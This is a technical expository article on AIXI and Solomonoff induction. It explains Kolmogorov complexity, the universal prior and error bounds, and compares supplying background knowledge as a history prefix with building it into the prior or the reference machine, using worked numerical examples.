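# Giving prior knowledge to AIXI and other universal Bayesian agents

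## AIXI, the universal prior and the cost of starting without knowledge

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He combined sequential decision theory, which works out the best actions for an agent that already has the right probabilities, with Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for making predictions when those probabilities are unknown. No computer can run AIXI, but it is of interest as an upper bound on machine intelligence, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the best understood one.

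The agent begins with a prior that spreads its belief over every environment a computer could simulate, and it must learn everything else from experience. A common objection is that designers usually know a great deal about the task, and AIXI has no way to use that knowledge. The usual reply is that anything digital, such as a compressed image, can be put into the agent's stream of observations before the task starts. Judging these arguments requires a measure of what an agent loses by not knowing something at the outset. The theory behind AIXI provides such a measure, expressed in bits.

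### Programs as hypotheses

A learner needs some preference among hypotheses before it sees any data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by counting functions. They consider functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and a learner that has seen 4 map to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 maps to 0, but of the 19^16 functions that fit these observations, exactly 19^15 (about 15 quintillion) map 0 to each possible value. A learner that weighs all functions equally therefore gives that guess a one in nineteen chance of being right. Whatever makes a learner prefer the straight line through the observed points is its inductive bias, which data alone cannot supply.

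Solomonoff's bias favours hypotheses that short programs can express. A hypothesis in this theory is a program that produces the observations, or produces probabilities for them. Program length depends on the programming language, so the theory fixes a reference machine: a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print x:

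K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near one million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is given y as input. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a long, intricate string repeated many times. The whole sequence is about as complex as a single copy of the string. If the machine is given one copy, a very short program can print the whole sequence, because it only has to repeat that copy. K(x|y) never exceeds K(x) by more than a small constant, since a program can ignore y, and the two are about equal when y has no bearing on x. The difference, K(x)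 − K(x|y), is the algorithmic mutual information of the two strings, which is the number of bits by which having one shortens the description of the other.

Complexity applies to whole environments too. Write ν for an environment, which here means anything that assigns probabilities to sequences of observations, and K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. The universal prior gives ν the weight 2^(-K(ν)), so that each extra bit of description halves the weight. Every computable environment keeps some weight, however small. Averaging the environments' predictions with these weights yields the universal mixture:

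ξ(x) = Σ 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all environments ν

A second route leads to nearly the same place. Feed the reference machine a stream of fair coin flips as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. A given program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(-n), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(-length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x

where "minimal" rules out programs with idle bits tacked on at the end. Nobody has written a preference for simplicity into this definition. Short programs dominate the sum because coin flips hit on them more often. M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, closely enough that it is common to swap one for the other, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) does. The agreement concerns predictions only. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, points out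 that two different sets of weights over hypotheses can produce almost the same mixture. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with M.

### Updating on a short sequence

This example illustrates the method with four programs whose lengths are invented. Printing zeros forever takes 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8. Fair coin flipping takes 4 bits (1/16), repeating 01 takes 5 bits (1/32) and repeating 0100 takes 7 bits (1/128). The example leaves out all other programs and rescales the four weights to sum to one. The data are 010101. After each bit, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that bit, then rescales the weights again.

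| Seen so far | Zeros | Coin | 01 repeated | 0100 repeated | Probability given to the next bit | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.552 | 0.276 | 0.138 | 0.034 | 0.862 (for 0) | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.280 (for 1) | 1.84 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.857 (for 0) | 0.22 |
| 010 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.750 (for 1) | 0.42 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.944 (for 0) | 0.08 |
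| 01010 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.971 (for 1) | 0.04 |

The simplest program has the most weight at first, but the second bit eliminates it, and the fourth bit eliminates the program that repeats 0100. The data never rule out the coin, but it gives each bit a probability of only one half, so its weight steadily falls relative to that of the program that predicts every bit with certainty.

### The price of ignorance

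The last column shows the log loss in bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The loss totals 2.81 bits over the six steps, and most of it comes from the step that ruled out the zeros. A predictor's regret is its log loss minus a rival's. Someone who knew the pattern from the start would have had no loss, so the mixture's regret against that rival is 2.81 bits.

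The regret will hardly grow from there, however long the pattern continues. The mixture's probability for any sequence is a sum, and one of its terms is the rival's probability multiplied by the rival's weight. The mixture's probability is therefore at least that product, and taking logarithms shows that the regret is at most log(1/weight). With the example's rescaled weights, this bound is 2.86 bits. In the full universal mixture, where the program keeps its original weight of 1/32, the bound is 5 bits, which is the length of the program that the learner was not given.

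The general result covers probabilistic environments as well. Let μ be the true environment, and measure each step's error by the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and the true probabilities. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the bound on the expected total over all time:

total expected error ≤ K(μ) ln 2

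The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits to natural logarithms. When μ produces one fixed sequence, the same bound applies to a simpler measure of error, 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct symbol. Each error 1 − p is at most −ln p, and the terms −ln p add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The mixture gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^(-K(μ)), so the errors sum to at most K(μ) ln 2. In the table they sum to 1.34, and the bound is 5 ln 2, or about 3.47.

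The bound therefore limits the total error of a predictor that starts with no knowledge to an amount proportional to the length of the description it lacked. Because this total is finite, the errors must die away, but the bound does not determine when they occur. It can also be very loose. Rathmanner and Hutter consider an environment that shows the same image over and over, where the image has a complexity of about a million bits. The bound then allows errors on the order of a million, although anyone who has seen the image once can predict the rest. A separate bound on future errors captures this.

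In general, a cleverer prior can't improve the error bound by much. Hutter shows that any other prior that a short program can compute leads to a bound at best a constant better, and that for most environments a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. The program has to be short because a long one may already contain the answer. Ebtekar and colleagues make this more precise by showing that, up to a constant, M's regret against any rival is at most the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data. A rival can therefore beat M by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data in advance. A long program full of random bits may be very complex, but it gains no significant advantage if those bits are unrelated to the data.

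### From prediction to action

AIXI extends the scheme to an agent whose choices affect what it sees. In each cycle the agent sends out an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. A hypothesis is now a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The prior gives q the weight 2^(-length(q)). The actions are inputs, so they do not count toward this length, and q does not have to model how the agent chose them. After some cycles, the remaining programs are those that, given the actions so far, print exactly the percepts so far.

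AIXI plans backwards from a last cycle, the horizon. For every history that might lead up to that cycle, it finds the action with the highest expected reward, using the mixture's probabilities for the percepts that could follow. It then does the same for the cycle before, counting both the immediate reward and the highest expected reward from later cycles, and continues back to the present. It takes the first action of the resulting plan, receives a real percept, drops the programs that failed to print it, and plans again. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

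A small example illustrates this backward calculation. Suppose the agent has two buttons and only two environment programs remain possible. The first program is one bit shorter than the second, so it has twice the weight. Under both programs the left button gives half a point. The right button gives nothing under the first program and a full point under the second. With one cycle left, the agent should press left, for half a point against an expected third of a point. With five cycles left, pressing left throughout gives 2.5 points. Trying the right button first gives 5 points if the second program is true, because the agent can keep pressing it, and 2 points if the first is true, because the agent can switch to the left button. The weighted average is 3, so the agent explores. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI has no separate rule for exploration and explores as a result of planning.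 If the first program is true, though, the agent loses half a point that a designer with the right knowledge could have saved.

The waste would be far larger in real tasks. Hutter notes that AIXI has no prior information about a game's rules and has to learn them by playing. An agent learning chess this way would begin with mostly illegal moves. Hutter also considered a system that sees through a video camera and typically exchanges about 65,000 bits with the world per cycle. He expected nothing useful from it until it had gone through more than about 65,000 cycles.

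AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. An agent specialised for a single environment may do better there. The choice of prior can also permanently fix how an agent behaves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), two identical agents learn to cooperate under one prior and defect forever under another.

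### Incomputability and the reference machine

Nobody can compute K, M or AIXI exactly. Suppose a search finds a 500-bit program that prints x. Proving that K(x) is 500 would require showing that no shorter program prints x. Some of the shorter programs never halt, and no general method can identify them all, because the halting problem is undecidable. A longer search can therefore lower the estimate of K(x) but can't confirm that it is exact. Estimates of M approach the true value from below, and again there is no way to tell how close they are.

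No computable predictor comes close enough to the universal prior to replace it. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that for any computable predictor there is another, about as fast, that confidently predicts the opposite each time. On data that suit the second predictor, the first falls behind without limit. Adding the second to the mixture doesn't help, because the combined predictor has an opposite too. AIXI inherits these problems and adds the difficulty of planning. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction, and Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which is defined by a complete search of the game tree that no machine will ever carry out. Real systems can still try to approximate it.

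The other weakness is the choice of reference machine, on which all complexities depend. Machine B can run programs written for machine A if they are preceded by an interpreter for A, so a string's complexity on B is at most its complexity on A plus the length of the interpreter. That length is the same for every string, so the difference stops mattering over a long enough sequence.

It may matter a great deal before that. A difference of c bits in complexity changes prior weight by a factor of up to 2^c, so a 1,000-bit interpreter can reorder hypotheses drastically. For any string, one can even build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, by wiring the string in. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological and assume a "natural" one, for which other natural machines have short interpreters. They admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition and that the obvious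 ways of choosing the most natural machine are circular. "Short" is also a loose standard, since Hutter counts 100 as a constant of reasonable size and is willing to go perhaps as far as 2^30, which in bits would be about 134 megabytes. When the data is shorter than a typical interpreter, the predictions can be almost anything.

The objection from prior knowledge is strongest here. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the constants become large in comparisons with specialised methods that exploit background information, which are the methods a practitioner would otherwise use. Building information into the machine isn't necessarily cheating if the information is true and relevant. But the machine is only one of the parts that someone has to fix before the first cycle. The others include the prior weights, the free input y in K(x|y), and the history of percepts, which starts empty but need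 not. Where among these could a designer put something already known?

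## Supplying knowledge as observations

A designer setting up AIXI chooses only a finite set of actions, a finite set of percepts, a reference machine and a lifetime (Hutter 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*). Once these are fixed, the formula determines every action the agent will take. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer exposition of the model, counts it as a strength that AIXI is "parameter-free" and does not depend on the environment or the application, but the objection from prior knowledge starts from the same fact.

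### The objection

A chess programmer builds the rules, the rough value of the pieces and many openings into the program. None of this knowledge has an obvious place in AIXI's formula. In Hutter's example, the agent instead gets a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. This reward carries very little information about how a knight moves, so a specialised chess program starts far ahead of AIXI.

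The gap is easier to measure with images. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) consider a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with about 16.8 million possible colours per pixel, which takes about 6.3 million bits to write out in full. They estimate that the complexity of interesting pictures is 10 to 100 times smaller than this, because they have structure that random pixels lack. An engineer can build a model of that structure into an image program, whereas AIXI has to discover it.

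The objection is strongest where feedback is scarce. Suppose an agent has to name one image from a large set, never sees the image, and learns only whether each guess was right. Chernov and colleagues point out that in the worst case it must try every other image first. If the image takes 20 bits to specify, that means about a million wrong guesses, and each further bit doubles the number. For an image of a million bits, the task is hopeless even with unlimited computing power. A designer who has the image on disk could remove the need for guessing by showing it to the agent once.

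Another version of the objection is that a designer can show AIXI anything, even an encyclopedia, but this would probably not help. To an agent with an empty history, the encyclopedia is a long string of characters. The agent doesn't know which characters stand for which parts of its other observations, or whether the text is true.

Proponents of the theory have conceded much of this. Rathmanner and Hutter list as a problem that Solomonoff induction does not explicitly account for relevant background knowledge, and add that other methods may do better on short sequences and specific problems. Hutter had already written in 2007 that forecasters often have extra information which "could and should be used". Yet Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, describes universal agents as able to "optimally use prior information about the environment if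 it is available". These positions are compatible because, although AIXI's formula has no explicit input for background knowledge, any such knowledge can be included in the history.

### Predicting from a longer history

The reply therefore leaves the formula as it is. The designer writes the knowledge as a string y, puts it in front of the data x, and lets the predictor treat the two as one sequence. The string y is the prefix. Hutter and Rathmanner and Hutter both propose this, next to an alternative that conditions the prior on y and that the latter two consider nearly equivalent in theory. The probability of x is then

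M(x|y) = M(yx) / M(y)

This ratio is the share, by weight, of programs printing y that go on to print x. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, uses the same ratio for every prediction from past data. The predictor therefore treats a prefix supplied by a designer exactly as it treats data it gathered itself.

The earlier example with four programs shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose the designer supplies the first four bits, 0101, before scoring begins. These bits rule out the program that prints zeros and the program that repeats 0100, leaving the correct program with 0.889 of the weight. From then on, the mixture can lose at most 0.17 bits in total, however long the pattern continues, compared with 2.86 bits if it starts from an empty history. The mixture still loses the other 2.69 bits, but it loses them on the prefix, before anyone relies on its predictions.

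In Bayesian terms, the posterior after y serves as the prior for x. Hutter suggests that personal priors in general might arise this way. One would start from an objective prior, make all past experience explicit, compute the posterior, and use it as one's own prior. Rathmanner and Hutter note that an ideal agent that has run the method from "birth" already has everything it ever learned in its history, so it has no prior knowledge left to add. On this view, the comparison in the chess objection is uneven because a person learning chess has decades of observations to draw on, while AIXI is given none.

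A prefix is useful to the extent that it shares structure with the data. Suppose the shortest programs for the prefix y and the data x have 1,000 bits each, and both contain the same 600-bit routine. A single program that prints y and then x needs the routine only once, so it has 600 + 400 + 400 = 1,400 bits. Two separate programs would total 2,000 bits, so the single program's prior weight is 2^600 times greater. M(y) is roughly 2^(-1,000) and M(yx) is roughly 2^(-1,400), so M(x|y) is roughly 2^(-400). The prefix therefore reduces the log loss on x from about 1,000 bits to about 400.

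In general, K(yx) is at most K(y) + K(x|y) plus a constant, since a program can print y and then use it as input for printing x. Because −log M(x) is close to K(x), the loss on x is about K(x|y) bits after the prefix y, compared with about K(x) without it. The difference is the algorithmic mutual information of the two strings, which is zero if they are unrelated.

However, M and K agree only up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. This correction is small for a finite x, but it grows without limit as x gets longer, so the approximation can't support a guarantee about all future observations.

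### A bound on the errors still to come

Chernov and colleagues remove the difficulty. Let μ be the true environment and x_1:n the first n observations. They prove that the expected total error from observation n + 1 onwards, for ever, satisfies

expected future error ≤ (K(μ|x_1:n) + K(n)) ln 2 + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ, on n or on the observations. Without a prefix the corresponding bound is K(μ) ln 2. The main change is that the complexity of the environment gives way to its complexity for someone who has the observations at hand. If the prefix contains everything there is to know about μ, the first term nearly disappears.

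In the proof, the second term, K(n), comes from comparing M with a family of predictors, one for each n. Predictor n matches M for the first n observations. It then treats those observations as given and reweights each environment ν by 2^(-K(ν|x_1:n)), so that environments with a short description in terms of the prefix count most. These weights limit its regret against μ from that point to at most K(μ|x_1:n) bits. The predictor is also a hypothesis in M's mixture, and describing it takes K(n) bits plus a constant, since only n distinguishes it from the rest of the family. M's regret against it is therefore at most K(n) bits plus a constant.

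K(n) is at most about 2 log n, so a prefix of a million observations adds at most about 40 bits, plus a constant.

The new bound is far lower than the old one for the repeated million-bit image that Rathmanner and Hutter discuss. From an empty history, the old bound allows a total error of about 693,000. If the history already contains one copy of the image, I, a very short program can produce the entire future from that copy. K(μ|I) is then a constant, as is K(1), so the new bound allows only a handful of errors.

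Part of this drop comes from how observations divide up the data. One observation delivers the whole image, so even a predictor with no prefix makes only one large mistake. If the pixels instead arrive one bit at a time and have no remaining structure that the predictor can exploit, it gives each bit of the first copy a probability of about one half, and its errors over a million bits sum to about 500,000. The prefix then really does save hundreds of thousands of errors, because they all occur before the task starts.

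The prefix helps most for the agent that had to guess the image from rewards alone. Chernov and colleagues observe that the number of errors there grows as 2^K(μ), and that showing the image once reduces it to a constant. They also warn that when errors grow exponentially in complexity, a leftover term such as K(n) enters the exponent too, so 2 log n bits become a factor of n². This factor is harmless after one image, but it could make the guarantee very weak after a prefix of a million observations.

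A long prefix may also reduce the dependence on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a y that contains all scientific knowledge, so that almost any x would be a short addition to a very long string. If two machines' interpreters for each other take 1,000 bits, their log losses can differ by at most about 1,000 bits over the whole of yx, and a long y leaves many chances for that difference to arise before x begins. This works for machines that nobody has tailored to the prefix, but someone who knows y in advance can still construct a machine that predicts normally throughout y and absurdly just after it.

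### A compressed file and its pixels

The usual reply to the objection mentions compressed images, which are a less straightforward case than the repeated image. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at 24 bits each has 24 million bits. Suppose that its compressed file has 1 million bits, that the decoder, the program that turns such files back into pixels, takes 100,000 bits to specify, and that neither has a shorter description. Suppose also that the file and the decoder share no information. The file is the prefix, and the pixels follow it.

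Under Hutter's form of the earlier limit on regret, M's total log loss on a string is at most the length of any program that prints it. One program that prints the file and then the pixels contains the file's bits, the decoder and a short instruction to apply one to the other. This program is about 1,100,000 bits long, so M loses at most about that many bits on the whole sequence. It loses about 1,000,000 of them on the file alone, because the file has no description shorter than itself and M can predict its bits about as well as coin flips. That leaves at most about 100,000 bits of loss for the 24 million bits of pixels.

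Those 100,000 bits are the bits needed to specify the decoder. When the pixels begin, the hypothesis that they will match the decoded file has only about 2^(-100,000) of the surviving weight. A hypothesis that guesses colours at random starts with far more weight, but it loses 24 bits on every pixel, so the decoder hypothesis overtakes it after about 4,200 pixels, a little over four rows of the picture. Hypotheses that predict the pixels better than random guessing take longer to overtake. In every case, the total loss over the picture stays within the same limit, and the loss on pixels after the changeover is close to zero.

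If a second picture in the same format comes after its file, the predictor incurs almost no log loss on the picture's pixels, starting from the first one. The program now contains both files but only one copy of the decoder, and the predictor has already incurred the loss for the decoder. Averaged over a hundred pictures, the decoder adds 1,000 bits of loss per picture. The table gives the approximate log loss on the pixels of one picture after various prefixes.

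| What the history already contains | Log loss on the pixels (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,100,000 |
| The file of a different picture | 1,100,000 |
| A different picture's file and pixels | 1,000,000 |
| This picture's file | 100,000 |
| A different picture's file and pixels, then this picture's file | close to 0 |
| The decoder, in the reference machine's own code, then this picture's file | close to 0 |

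The second row matters most for the dispute. The predictor learns practically nothing about pictures from a compressed file alone. A good compressor removes the regularities that pictures share, such as smooth areas and repeated textures, and relies on the decoder, which is not in the file, to restore them. A designer who fills the prefix with compressed files and no pixels therefore supplies very little knowledge of what pictures look like, even if the files contain a great many bits.

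This claim is slightly too strong for real formats, which leave some redundancy in their files. Suppose a better model of pictures could shorten each file by 1 percent, or 10,000 bits, and that the decoder, the better model and the code to rebuild the original files take 300,000 bits together. After 30 files, the savings equal the extra program length. With more files, the ideal predictor favours a hypothesis that contains a decoder, even though the predictor has never received an uncompressed picture. A learner with limited computation may never find such a program.

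Chernov and colleagues consider a case close to the last row, in which the history holds a binary program for π followed by the digits of π. The future error is then at most about K(n), where n is the program's length. This bound can be exponentially smaller than the bound without the program in the history. The reference machine doesn't have to learn a decoder here because it already runs the code the program is written in, whereas it would have to learn the code of an image file.

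The worry about the encyclopedia has the same answer. A program has to connect the text with the agent's other observations, and its length counts against a hypothesis only once, as the decoder's does. This program may be very long, since it must turn sentences into expectations about camera images. A sensible prefix would therefore include examples of the connection, such as pictures with captions, just as it would include at least one file together with its pixels. The predictor doesn't need to assume that the text is true. Hypotheses on which the text matches the rest of the observations gain weight if it does match and lose weight if it does not.

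### Writing the prefix into AIXI's history

AIXI's history contains actions and rewards as well as observations, so a designer has to supply all three. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the history as a sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 ..., in which actions and percepts alternate. The agent's next action is a function of this history, whether or not the agent chose the earlier actions itself. The environment programs take actions as input, so they don't have to predict them. A designer can therefore write the first n cycles by hand and let the agent take over at cycle n + 1.

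The simplest way is to cut y into pieces y_1 to y_n and write

a° (y_1, r°) a° (y_2, r°) … a° (y_n, r°)

where a° is a filler action, the same in every cycle, and r° is a neutral reward, also the same in every cycle. With about 65,000 bits per cycle, the compressed file above fills 16 cycles and its pixels about 370. When AIXI begins to plan, its sum runs only over programs that print all these percepts when they receive the filler actions as input. That is the same filter as before, and y has done its work.

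The filler rewards do not count towards the total that AIXI maximises, because Hutter's formula sums rewards from the current cycle onwards, but they do count as evidence. After 370 cycles of the same reward, a program that gives that reward for ever, whatever the agent does, has considerable weight. The prefix also fits programs in which actions have no effect at all. It might seem that the agent would therefore conclude that nothing it does matters and behave arbitrarily.

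It would not, because a program in which actions change nothing adds the same amount to the expected reward of every plan and so doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The choice depends on the programs in which actions do make a difference, and all of these that survive must have printed y. The value of r° doesn't matter for the same reason. Rewards in *Quantum AIXI* lie between 0 and 1, so 0 is the worst possible outcome, whereas in the chess example 0 is halfway between losing and winning. In either case, a program that gives a constant reward whatever happens has no effect on the choice.

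A designer could put chess knowledge into the history in two forms. The first is a rule book and a collection of annotated games, written into the observations with filler actions and neutral rewards. The agent would then have to connect the book's notation with the codes for its own moves, a one-time overhead like that of the decoder. The second is a replay of recorded games through the agent's own channels, with one player's moves in the action slots, the opponent's replies as observations, and +1 or −1 as the reward at the end of each game. Replaying games needs no translation and shows directly how the environment responds to actions, but it is less compact and gives no information about moves the recorded players never tried.

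Other kinds of knowledge can be supplied in the same way. A defender of AIXI quoted in *The Problem with AIXI* points out that Hutter's equations do not restrict what sort of information enters the sensory channel, and suggests giving the agent a sense that reads its own working memory. The suggestion was made in a dispute about whether AIXI can form beliefs about its own hardware, but the point about the channel applies to any kind of knowledge, though the channel does limit the number of bits per cycle.

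### When the prefix misleads

A prefix can also make predictions worse. The simplest case is a string of n ones followed by a task that begins with a zero. Hutter shows that, up to a constant factor,

M(0|1^n) ≈ 2^(-K(n))

A program that prints n ones and then a zero must encode n, which takes K(n) bits, while a program that prints ones forever does not. For most n near a million, K(n) is at least 20 bits, so the predictor assigns the zero a probability of about one in a million or less. Its loss on that zero is therefore about 20 bits or more, compared with about one bit without the prefix.

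The loss is larger when n has a shorter description than other numbers of similar size. Rathmanner and Hutter compare 1,000,000 ones with 982,093 ones. The predictor gives a zero a higher probability after the first string, though still a very low one, because "a million" is a shorter description than "982,093". Hutter calls such values magic numbers. He concedes that they look strange, but notes that exceptional events do sometimes fall on round dates and that the errors still have a finite sum.

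Chernov and colleagues use nearly the same example, zeros followed by ones, to show that K(n) has to appear in their bound. Anyone who has the prefix can describe the environment in a few bits by counting the zeros and then switching to ones. K(μ|x_1:n) is therefore a constant, but the predictor still loses about K(n) bits at the switch, because the only information about the environment it lacks is that the switch comes now.

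The same construction also limits the damage. Consider a predictor that uses M for the first n symbols and then starts afresh, as if the history were empty. Describing it takes about K(n) bits, so it has a weight of about 2^(-K(n)) in M's mixture, and it follows that

M(yx) ≥ c · 2^(-K(n)) · M(y) · M(x)

for some constant c and every prefix y of length n. Dividing by M(y) and taking logarithms shows that no prefix, however false or irrelevant, can raise the log loss on x by more than K(n) bits and a constant. A good prefix of a million bits can save up to about a million bits of loss. The worst one costs around 40.

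A designer can reduce even this possible damage by padding the prefix to a length with a short description, such as 2^20, which lowers K(n) to a few bits. Ending the prefix with a marker that appears nowhere else in it is better still. The predictor that starts afresh can then wait for the marker and does not have to contain n, so the possible damage shrinks to a constant. Chernov and colleagues prove a related bound that replaces K(n) with the number of bits needed to state how untypical the observations are of the environment. In their example, a block of n 0s followed by a 1 repeats for ever. After the first 1, which shows where the block ends, the bound falls from about K(n) to about K(K(n)). If n is around a million, this means describing a number of around 20 instead of n itself.

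Most false knowledge is only partly false, and its net effect is then better than the worst case suggests. Suppose the game records in the prefix come from a variant of chess without castling, and the task is the standard game. Given the records, the standard rules can be described briefly as the variant's rules plus castling. The bound includes the length of that addition and K(n), which together are much smaller than the bound for learning chess from nothing. The predictor's error will be large the first time a king and a rook move together, but very small the second time.

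These limits apply to a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent, however, may avoid the action that would expose its mistake. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a universal prior under which AIXI keeps to an arbitrary policy because it expects zero reward forever if it deviates. A false prefix that produced similar beliefs could go uncorrected for the same reason.

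## Putting knowledge into the prior or the reference machine

A statistician who knows something before the data arrive would normally write it into the prior rather than encode it as data. The designer of a universal agent can do the same. The history then starts empty, so nobody has to make up filler actions or neutral rewards. The knowledge affects the agent's first decision because it changes the weights of the hypotheses before the first percept.

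### Three ways to change the starting point

The most direct method leaves the reference machine alone and gives it the background knowledge y as a free input. Hutter suggests writing out everything one knows about the problem and placing it on an extra input tape, which every program can read at no cost. An environment ν then has the weight

2^(-K(ν|y)) instead of 2^(-K(ν))

Suppose the shortest program for a game of chess against a certain opponent has 5,000 bits, of which 2,000 encode the rules. If the prior knowledge y contains the rules, a program needs only the other 3,000 bits and a short instruction to read the rules from y, so the environment's weight rises by a factor of nearly 2^2,000. In AIXI, each environment program likewise reads y along with the agent's actions, and its weight depends only on its own length.

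A designer can also choose a different reference machine, one on which known things have short programs. A machine with a built-in instruction for setting up a chess board would do this for chess. Solomonoff favoured this kind of choice. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015), he found a universal machine he considered objective but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He thought algorithmic probability needed to be subjective and that this was a merit.

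Özkural's own proposal starts from the other end and takes the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it, and nobody has to choose a programming language. Such a machine works at the lowest possible level, however, and Özkural accepts that large-scale problems would be infeasible on it without knowledge of the domain. The remedy is to put that knowledge in a memory bank B:

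P_U1(x) = P_U(x|B)

Here U1 is a machine with a lot of built-in knowledge and U has none. The equation means that we can always move a machine's built-in knowledge to a separate store without changing the predictions.

Ebtekar and colleagues build their theory on a reference machine that has a tape with background data q, which could be a snapshot of a computer's disks and the World Wide Web. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program consists of random bits and it can consult q. Information is more accessible the shorter the string needed to point to it. One can point to *Hamlet* with the full text, a compressed file, a one-line download command or the words "Text of Hamlet", depending on what the reader already has.

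An address in a store of a trillion bits takes only about 40 bits, so a program needs few extra bits to use almost anything in the store. But adding more data doesn't always help. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself, so the library adds no useful information.

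The three methods overlap a great deal. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that anything finite in a store can also go into the description of a new reference machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a theorem that varying the universal machine gives exactly the same set of predictors as varying the computable weights in the mixture, so choosing a machine is the same as choosing a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues still prefer to keep the store separate, because the constants in their results then depend only on a reference machine that everyone could agree on, while each person's knowledge appears explicitly as q.

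### Whether extra knowledge can mislead

Hutter claims that extra knowledge y supplied on the input tape "never misguides", because a program can ignore y, so K(μ|y) is at most K(μ) plus a constant, where μ is the true environment. Adding y changes the upper bound on the total expected error from K(μ) ln 2 to K(μ|y) ln 2. This bound can fall a lot if y is relevant to μ, and it rises by at most a constant if y is useless or false.

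A similar argument applies to the predictions. Suppose the instruction to ignore y takes c bits. Every old program still works with that instruction in front, so M^y gives any sequence at least 2^(-c) times the probability that M gives it. The log loss therefore rises by at most c bits on any data. This is slightly better than the guarantee for a prefix of n symbols, where the loss could rise by up to about K(n) bits.

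"Never" is still too strong, because if c is 20, a false y could make the correct first symbol up to about a million times less probable than it would be without y. The predictor will recover, and 20 bits are trivial over a long run, but the long run may not matter to an agent that has to make one important decision at the start.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only knowledge that programs can ignore, so it doesn't protect a designer who sets the weights by hand. If the designer is convinced that the true environment is impossible and gives it a weight of 2^(-1,000), the bound allows a total error of about 693. If the weight is zero, no amount of data can raise it. A hand-picked reference machine carries the same risk, because the interpreter needed to undo its bias may be very long. If an agent chooses its own observations, a bad enough prior can even prevent the experience that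 would correct it.

### Why the prior and the prefix nearly agree

Supplying y as a free input and supplying it as early observations seem very different, but they lead to almost the same predictions. The loss on x after the prefix y is the loss on the whole string yx minus the loss on y, or roughly K(yx) − K(y). The chain rule for complexity splits up the first term. To describe two strings, one can describe y first and then x with the help of y:

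K(y, x) = K(y) + K(x | y, K(y)) + O(1)

Subtracting K(y) leaves K(x | y, K(y)), and the loss when y is a free input is roughly K(x | y). So the two routes agree except for a few terms that this calculation drops.

The calculation ignores several terms. The string yx doesn't show where y ends, and stating this takes up to K(n) bits, where n is the length of y. The chain rule also conditions on K(y), which someone who has y does not in general know, since no program can compute it. Stating K(y) takes only about log n bits. The calculation also ignores constants and the logarithmic gap between M and K.

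Comparing the two predictors directly avoids the replacement of M by K. Let k be the predictor's loss on y itself, rounded down to a whole number of bits. Then

−K(k|y) − c ≤ (loss on x after the prefix y) − (loss on x with y as free input) ≤ K(n) + c

The upper limit, like the K(n) in the bound on future errors, comes from a predictor in M's mixture that starts to treat y as free input after n symbols. The lower limit holds because a program that has y and k can imitate the predictor that saw y as a prefix. For a y of a million bits, each of these terms is at most a few dozen bits, so if y holds 100,000 bits of useful knowledge, it hardly matters where a designer puts y.

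However, a few dozen bits can decide a single prediction. After a prefix of n ones, M assigns a probability of only about 2^(-K(n)) to a zero coming next. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a predictor with the same ones in its store gives a zero at least some fixed positive probability, and that this bound holds whatever the store contains.

The predictor that has observed n ones in its sequence must not do much worse than the rule "always one", which has been right n times. If the ones are instead supplied in a file, the predictor has not made any predictions yet, so it must allow for the possibility that its task is unrelated to the file.

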